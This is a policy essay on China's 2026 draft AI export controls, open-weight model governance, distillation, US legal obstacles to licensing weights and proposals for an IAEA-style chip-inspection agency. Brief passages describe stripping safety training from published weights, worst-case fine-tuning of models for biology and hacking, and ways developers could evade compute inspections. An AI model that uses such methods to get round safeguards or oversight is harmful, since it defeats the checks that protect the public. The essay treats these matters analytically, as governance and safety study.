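China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued the draft, which would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (商务部, 2026). The existing *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (MOFCOM, 2025) has two parts. Companies may not export anything in the first part, and they need a licence for anything in the second. The draft would add 14 technologies to the first part and 26 to the second.

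In AI, the draft bans exports of technology for generating and continually altering malicious code, and of models trained on "core data", the Chinese legal category for the data that matter most to national security. It also bans exports of advanced AI agents built specially or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, lists voiceprint recognition and some designs for stacked AI chips among the items that need a licence. The core technologies of the most powerful language models and AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities also need licences.

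Some items on the list are clearly relevant to weapons. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports a proposed ban on exporting methods for genetically modifying pathogens, or for enhancing their traits by growing them through many generations. But the list would also ban exporting technology for making perovskite solar modules. The ministry justifies the solar entries by citing uses in space and defence, though these entries also protect an industry that China dominates.

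商务部 (2026) promised reporters that it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but not for preventing weapons proliferation, because an old method for making a virus more dangerous is no safer than when it was new.

The government also wants to stop Chinese start-ups from moving abroad and selling themselves to foreign companies. In the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) traces the draft partly to Manus, which developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus abandoned it in August.

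The ministries took comments until 15 November, so the final catalogue may differ from the October draft. But companies already have to register before exporting a listed technology, a requirement that began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company sells the technology, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and it also covers exports already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. When they register, they have to name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

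### Publishing is easier than selling

The draft treats a powerful language model differently depending on how the developer makes it available abroad. The table assumes that the model needs a licence but is not banned outright.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | No control |
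| Runs it in the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Has already published the weights | No control |

Suppose a German hospital wants to run a Chinese model on its own servers to keep patient records in the building. The developer would need an ordinary licence to install it there. If the developer instead published the weights for everyone, including the hospital, it would get a licence almost automatically, which the ministry calls "即报即出" (roughly "file and go").

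This is backwards as a way of keeping a dangerous model out of the wrong hands. It is easier to understand as industrial policy, because published models bring Chinese developers a worldwide following, while a private sale could give one foreign rival something nobody else has.

Officials had considered a stricter approach. In July the ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu how to limit foreigners' downloads of model weights while still letting them use the models online, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks covered China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. By October the government had settled on automatic licences for open releases. Lawyers who took part in the consultations said the entries had changed over several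 months and the final policy reflected many of the companies' suggestions, according to 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

An automatic licence still has some value to the government. Officials learn of a release before it happens, and they could stop granting the licence automatically if a model alarmed them. The United States kept a similar power over encryption products after 2000. The Chinese procedure seems to be quick so far. 玉渊谭天 reported that, within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. DeepSeek's models were already available abroad, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so the registrations did not open a new market.

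### Three tests for a powerful model

A language model's core technology needs a licence if it meets any one of three tests, according to 荣:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
3. It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first two tests can give very different results, even though they seem to measure roughly the same thing. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The factor is 6 because training takes about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four to learn from the error.

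A "dense" model uses all its parameters to process each token. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹²) tokens, or about 8.3 trillion. Many recent models are "sparse", so they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a 2-trillion-parameter model uses 100 billion of them at a time, it reaches the same total after 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) tokens, or about 167 trillion. The sparse model needs 20 times as much text to reach the compute threshold, even though both models take up the same disk space.

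The first three models below are invented. The last is DeepSeek's V3, from 2024.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Test met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and dense | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Size and compute |
| Large and sparse | 2 trillion | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Size only |
| Smaller and dense | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Compute only |
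| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Neither |

Neither number is a reliable guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model from the same year as V3, took more than ten times as much computing to train, yet V3 matched or beat it on many standard benchmarks. A threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip. Neither numerical test would cover the sparse model in the table if its designers removed 1% of its parameters.

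Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 meets the size test. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world when it came out in July, according to 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). 荣 writes that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also meet the size test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small for that test but meets the ranking test. In practice, the draft would restrict ERNIE 5.0 the most because Baidu has not published it, while the exemption for published technology covers the open versions of the other three.

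The ranking test avoids the problem that made CoCom's computer limits obsolete, because the top ten changes as models improve. But rankings differ, since one model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, so officials have to choose which ranking to use. A foreign company could also change a Chinese model's legal position by releasing a better model that pushes it from tenth place to eleventh. If the Chinese model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, it would still be just as useful for that after the drop.

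The draft also sets thresholds for AI agents, which DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes as one of the draft's main targets. According to 荣, one threshold covers planning technology that can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing the task and a 90% success rate on the steps. Another covers systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once.

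A success rate depends on which tasks the tester chooses, so these figures are less exact than the entry for reaction vessels. It may also be a lower bar than it appears. If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, and every step has to work, it finishes a 20-step task only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

Size and compute are still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, because a developer knows them before release and an official can check them against records. The EU and California already use compute thresholds this way. If a harmless model exceeds one of these thresholds, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but if an export control covered the same model by mistake, the developer could lose a foreign customer.

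### Learning from another company's model

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes compute thresholds even less reliable, because a developer can obtain some of a large model's ability without repeating its training. Companies often distill their own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples generated with R1.

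Distillation takes very little extra computing. If each of those examples were 5,000 tokens long, training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion operations, or about 7.7 × 10²⁰, roughly 1/130,000 of the Chinese threshold. The small model must already have had its own basic training, and distillation does not give it everything the larger one can do. But no one could tell from its size or compute where its skill came from.

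The United States treats distillation by Chinese companies as a security problem. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

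In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is standard, but that does not settle whether a company may use false accounts to get around a supplier's terms.

It is uncertain how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In November Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said the American government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The government has an interest in blaming something it can try to stop, and people close to the developers have their own reasons to play distillation down. If the official is right, controls on chips and weights don't block the main way Chinese models have narrowed the gap, because distillation requires only access to a model's answers.

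The Chinese draft leaves the same route open to foreign companies, which could query a restricted Chinese model through its API and train on the replies without anyone needing an export licence. China's government may think it has little to lose from this while American models are ahead.

### What remains controllable after publication

Once weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, watch how people use it or cut off a customer. It can't rely on the model's refusals either, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A website hosting the weights can delete them, but copies would survive elsewhere, as copies of the plastic pistol's design files did.

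Hardware still partly limits who can run a published model. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up four bits, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes ten of them. Few individuals own such equipment, and a cloud company that rents it out can check who its customers are. But ten chips are far easier to obtain than the thousands needed to train a frontier model, and smugglers have moved them in much larger quantities. Smaller models, including distilled ones, need less hardware.

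The best time for a developer to find out what a hostile user might do with a model is before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025, by training the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In biology, the trained model did slightly better than existing open models but was weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the public could use only as a service. OpenAI then released the gpt-oss models. This method rightly measures how much a release adds to what people can already download, but the company that wanted to publish the model also ran the test.

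Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a hostile user has less to recover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such texts, and the filtering did not noticeably harm its other abilities.

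Filtering training data withstands further training much better than refusal training does. However, by the usual formula, training on 300 million tokens would take one high-end chip less than a day, so a well-equipped team could train the model for longer. The model could also use dangerous information that someone gave it, and nobody can filter the training data of a model that is already public.

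### Could the United States license published weights?

American export law exempts published software, so the US government would have to change its rules before it could require a licence to publish weights. A developer could then challenge the requirement under the First Amendment as a prior restraint, as Bernstein did over encryption.

The developer would argue that publishing weights is a way to communicate with other researchers, who study, criticise and build on them. The government would answer that nobody reads weights. Judges protected source code in the encryption cases because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but a file of 2 trillion numbers, which no person chose individually, conveys almost nothing until a computer runs it.

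Even a court that accepted that model weights are speech might allow a licensing requirement. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a program for unscrambling DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order addressed what the program did and not the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, the government must show that a restriction serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

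A compute threshold would fit this reasoning in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the content of a model's output. But it would also cover many harmless models, which makes it harder to show that the burden is necessary. A licence requirement for models that can produce instructions for growing a pathogen would target the danger more directly, but it would depend on the content of their output, and judges usually review content restrictions more strictly.

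The government might still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even when the support was entirely speech. But that case concerned help for particular groups, whereas publishing a model makes it available to everyone. A licence requirement for sending unpublished weights to a particular foreign customer would be easier to defend, because the developer could still speak to the public.

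In the nearest case from nuclear history, a federal judge in 1979 temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information, so the case never settled whether the government could block such an article. An order against publishing model weights would lose its purpose in the same way if a foreign developer released an equally capable model.

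The American government has so far chosen to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Models have become far more capable since, so the finding needs revisiting, but the legal and practical obstacles to requiring a licence have not changed much.

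### American companies that use Chinese models

American policymakers have worried about imports as well as exports. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

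Some of the usual fears about Chinese technology apply less to model weights. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send data to China, and the Chinese government can't switch the model off. But the model may have weak safeguards, or a hidden flaw that the company cannot find by inspecting the weights. A company that builds its products around one developer's models also depends on that developer to keep publishing new ones.

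The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A purchasing rule is easier to enforce than a ban on downloads because it applies to companies that want federal contracts, much as the DNA screening policy applies to laboratories that want federal grants. The rule could reduce dependence on China, but it would not stop criminals from using the same models.

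The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with any plan to restrict weights. If American developers stopped publishing their best models, some customers would pay to use them online, but those who needed to run a model on their own machines would have more reason to choose a Chinese one.

### Openness and irreversible spread

Publishing a model's weights has considerable benefits. Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, or to repeat someone else's experiment years later, when the company may have withdrawn the model from its service. A university or a small company can adapt an open model to a local language for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one.

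For smaller economies, independence may matter as much as price. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable lost it during the June shutdown, but no government could have disabled a model on the hospital's own computers. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) expected the spread of Chinese open-weight models to change who has access to the technology and whom they rely on for it. They urged policymakers to study how people deploy the models before acting.

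玉渊谭天 also makes a security argument for openness. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so open weights let many governments and laboratories look for flaws instead of leaving the job to a few companies. The account is close to the Chinese state, which has an interest in promoting Chinese models, but much of the argument is correct. Outside cryptographers found weaknesses in encryption methods because the methods were open to them. The comparison fails for repairs, because people who want a flaw can keep the old version of a model after the developer corrects the next one.

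The main reason to treat the most dangerous models separately is that a developer cannot take weights back after publishing them, but one that waits can still publish later. Researchers and poorer countries go without the model in the meantime, though most of that loss ends when the weights come out.

A delay therefore makes more sense than a permanent ban, and only for models that tests show are much more capable in a dangerous field than anything people can already download. The developer could sell access for a year while DNA suppliers improved their screening and software companies fixed the vulnerabilities the model had found. Developers of most open models could publish as they do now. But if a competitor in another country released an equally capable model after three months, defenders would have had three months to prepare instead of a year, and the first developer would have given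 up its place as the leading open supplier.

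## Proposals for an atomic-energy-style agency for AI

Holding back a dangerous model works best if foreign competitors do the same. Governments could agree to require this of all their developers, but each would want proof that the others were complying. The best-known proposal for verifying compliance is an international agency that would inspect large AI projects the way the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material.

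In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke favourably of the idea that year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also held up the IAEA as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which opposes the idea. Altman and Hassabis run companies that the agency would inspect. Their support may be sincere, but inspections could also favour large companies, which can bear the cost more easily than newcomers can.

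### The nuclear bargain

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology and in return let inspectors check that they were not using it to make bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later made these inspections, called safeguards, compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. The bargain works partly because a country that wants a foreign reactor or fuel usually has to accept inspectors to get it.

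The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, and only at civilian sites they choose. Two of them, the United States and China, host most of the largest AI training runs, so an AI agency would mainly have to inspect the two countries best able to refuse. The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent on this point because it applies the same inspection rules to every member.

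IAEA safeguards work like a stock audit. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left, so if inspectors measure only 82 kg, 8 kg is missing. That is one "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a bomb. The figure for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month because a state could turn it into a weapon in weeks.

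The audit has limits even for plutonium. If a large plant processes eight tonnes a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also use cameras and seals. The audit covers only what a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly in buildings at a site they had regularly visited. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

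### Counting chips instead of plutonium

An AI agency would need its own significant quantity, the number of chips at which it could no longer rule out the training of a dangerous model. If it set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law and China's draft controls, reaching that limit in 100 days would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can in theory perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would complete about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3.46 × 10²¹ gives about 29,000 chips.

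A project that size is hard to hide. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A developer could use fewer chips for longer, but 10,000 would take 289 days and 1,000 would take almost eight years. The agency could therefore ignore most universities and small companies.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company declares 300,000 chips but has secretly moved 29,000 of them to another site. If inspectors ask to see 30 chips chosen at random by serial number, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

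The trouble is that the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, while 25 kg of uranium-235 will always be enough for a bomb. The table uses invented rates of improvement and assumes that the agency wants to detect a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

| What has changed | Operations needed | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
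| Chips are twice as fast | 10²⁶ | 14,500 |
| Training methods need a third as much computing | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| Both | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| Both, twice over | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 800 |

By the last row of the table, an agency that still looked for clusters of 29,000 chips would miss nearly everything that mattered. If it looked for 800 missing chips among 300,000 instead, inspectors would have to check about 1,100 serial numbers for the same 95% chance of catching the company, and they would have to visit many more companies.

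Counting chips also reveals little about how they are being used. A chip can be in its recorded location and still be helping to train a forbidden model, whereas plutonium in a sealed container cannot be part of a bomb. Large AI companies own far more than 29,000 chips and use many of them to answer customers' questions. If a company switched 290,000 chips to training, it could finish the run in ten days, between two monthly inspections.

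Some researchers want to build the checks into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. With offline licensing, a chip needs a new authorisation code after a set amount of work. With a "fixed set", chips can exchange data quickly only within a small group, which makes it hard to combine thousands of them for one training run. A global registry would record who owns each chip. The paper acknowledges that not all of these mechanisms are ready for use. One of its co-authors is from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Chips already in data centres would also need to be modified or replaced.

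Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a way to handle falling thresholds, in which an expert panel would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less computing than before. This is sensible, but the panel would need developers to report their figures honestly, and it could act only after someone had trained the more efficient model.

The paper also mentions two limits common in regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. They would cover very different projects. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be roughly at the cluster limit, and at 40% efficiency it would reach the training limit in about three days. A cluster half that size would fall below the cluster limit but still reach the training limit within a week.

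Counting chips does not help with a model whose weights someone has already stolen or downloaded, because running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 differ by several significant quantities.

### Is AI too different from uranium?

An AI Frontiers article argues that the nuclear model does not fit AI because AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. The article says that AI might make weapons easier to build, but that having more physics PhDs does too, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

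AI's wide range of uses is a good argument against inspecting everyone who uses it, but a weaker one against inspecting a few very large training projects. Chemical weapons inspectors already visit factories, even though the chemical industry makes countless legitimate products. The PhD comparison is also weak, because an AI model, unlike a physicist, can be copied quickly and in large numbers.

The article also calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. In AI, chips come closest to meeting that condition, but people smuggle them, other countries may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

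Supporters of compute governance, the regulation of AI through access to computing power, answer that chips still offer more control than data or algorithms do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, summarises the exchange. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are physical and that few companies make them, but accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a model's weights has no real nuclear equivalent. Baker, who studied how nuclear arms treaties were verified, thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

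The cartel argument also matters less for an agreement between the United States and China than for a plan to keep AI from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles to check whether the other side was keeping its promise, even though neither could stop the other from building more. Chips can provide some of the same verification without being scarce. Scarcity matters much more when the aim is to stop a third country from getting the technology.

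The AI Frontiers article also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat it, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees as models improve. Any line between permitted and forbidden models is therefore somewhat arbitrary. But some mistakes by inspectors would be tolerable, because a country that secretly exceeded the limit by 20% would probably gain only a small advantage. The exception would be a model that could speed up AI research enough to turn a small lead into a large one. The article accepts that a future superintelligence might have such an all-or-nothing effect, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

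The article instead favors building on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set or enforce standards for widely used technologies. This approach suits AI used in hospitals or cockpits, because the seller must seek approval first. It is less helpful for a model that a company or government trains for its own use and never sells.

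### What researchers take from nuclear history

The IAEA is only one of the nuclear precedents in Hatz's review, and the proposals based on them differ greatly in how much power governments would give up.

| Nuclear precedent | What it would mean for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | An international body controls the most dangerous work itself | Governments would have to surrender a strategic technology |
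| IAEA | Inspectors check projects run by companies or governments | Software changes quickly and is hard to monitor |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty ("NPT+") | Few states develop the most advanced AI, and they accept rules on its use and share its benefits | Other states may see the division as unfair |
| Atoms for Peace ("Chips for Peace") | Members regulate their developers, share benefits and restrict supplies to non-members | The club may widen the gap between rich and poor countries |
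| Mutual assured destruction ("Mutual Assured AI Malfunction") | Rivals threaten to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI | An act of sabotage could start a wider conflict |
| Nuclear power regulation | Developers must show their own government that risks are below a set limit | Even developers do not fully understand how their models work |

Most of the studies that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limitations, and many favour combining features of several institutions. Hatz argues that the analogy is still valuable because researchers can draw concepts and lessons about past failures from it, and because it makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These benefits help people think about AI, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors needs a workable design. The review also included only studies that used the nuclear precedent to make recommendations, so it provides little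 evidence of how many specialists reject the comparison altogether.

The most useful warning from nuclear history is that states may reject international control if they distrust the motives of the country proposing it. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, presented the Baruch Plan to the UN in 1946. Under the plan, an international organisation would have controlled fissile materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further.

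A limit on training would raise the same suspicion if it came from the country with the best models. If every developer had to stop at 10²⁶ operations tomorrow, companies that had already passed that point would keep their models, and the others could not catch up by training at the same scale. China would have little reason to see this as neutral. American officials would also have doubts, because Chinese developers trail by months and a pause could let them close the gap through better algorithms or distillation.

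Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that investing in safety can increase the overall danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. In their model, races between closely matched rivals were particularly dangerous. Ding studied past American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing complex safety technology takes a great deal of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. An American laboratory that explained exactly how it protects a model might also reveal how the model works.

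### What inspections would do to innovation

No one can measure the economic cost of an agency that does not exist, but much of it would depend on the agency's design. Counting chips and reading electricity meters would reveal little about a company's methods. Inspectors might need to see code, data or logs to establish what a training run is for, and these are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A rival government could also try to place a spy among the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access", in which a site can shield sensitive information during an inspection. This would be hard to copy for AI because inspectors would have no banned chemical to test for, and hiding the sensitive parts of a system could also hide the violation.

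AI Frontiers has also published an argument for a less technical approach, in which the United States and China would give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would not require waiting for special chips, but it would expose far more commercial information than a count would.

Delay would also cost developers money. At an invented rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the 29,000 chips in the example cost about $1.4 million a day. A developer that had to wait ten days for an inspector's approval would lose about $14 million in idle hardware, or a tenth of the cost of the run. It could reduce that loss by using the chips for other work in the meantime, but a start-up that had rented them for a fixed period might not be able to.

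A limit on computing would also give developers a stronger reason to look for methods that use fewer operations, which might be good for science but would make the limit obsolete sooner. If the agency kept lowering the limit in response, the limit would eventually apply to the smaller companies and universities it was originally meant to exempt.

Shared benefits could offset some of these drawbacks. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming, which gives those without nuclear weapons a reason to support it. An AI agency could offer computing time or access to advanced models, perhaps to laboratories that could never afford them. The offer would have to be generous because, unlike enriched uranium, good open-weight models can be downloaded, and a country that can get one already has much of what it needs.

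States left outside the agency are a problem for both safety and fairness. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal would restrict essential supplies to countries that do not take part, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade with non-members. That would encourage them to join, but also to build their own chip industry. A country that refused might welcome developers who wanted to avoid inspection. Suppliers might also decide that an outsider was too important to exclude, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did in 2008 when it allowed its members nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

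### Diplomacy in late 2026

By 2026 the AI companies were discussing bodies less like the IAEA. In July, Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei each published a plan for regulation. They agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about the US government's role, according to Constantin (*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on an industry body based on the one that oversees American brokers (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). That month OpenAI also called for a global coalition led by the United States (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026), and Altman asked the UN Security Council for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

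In November, Altman and Brockman went further, saying that AI companies should agree to limit how capable their systems become and to put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). An industry body could probably agree on tests faster than the UN could. But American companies cannot inspect a Chinese competitor, and China is no more likely to accept American-led inspections than the Soviet Union was in 1946.

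During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China took a much smaller first step than creating an agency, agreeing to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The two governments' statements match almost word for word, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement.

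US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could help, because inspectors from two countries cannot enforce a limit on dangerous models until they agree on how to identify them. A week later, public statements still had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

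Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. A promise about military decisions would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile launch whether a person or a program gave the order.

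On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading countries, the signatories could compare test results and learn from one another's accidents, but they could not verify a limit on the world's largest training runs.

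Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Summit participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country some computing power, which resembles the benefit-sharing half of the nuclear bargain.

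The next day Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He called for common ways to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced systems. An inspectorate would need these, but governments could also adopt them without one.

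The American government is the most obvious obstacle. Four days before Guterres spoke in Barbados, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). A year would also be quick compared with the IAEA, which came into existence in 1957, more than three years after Eisenhower's speech, and had both superpowers as members from the start.
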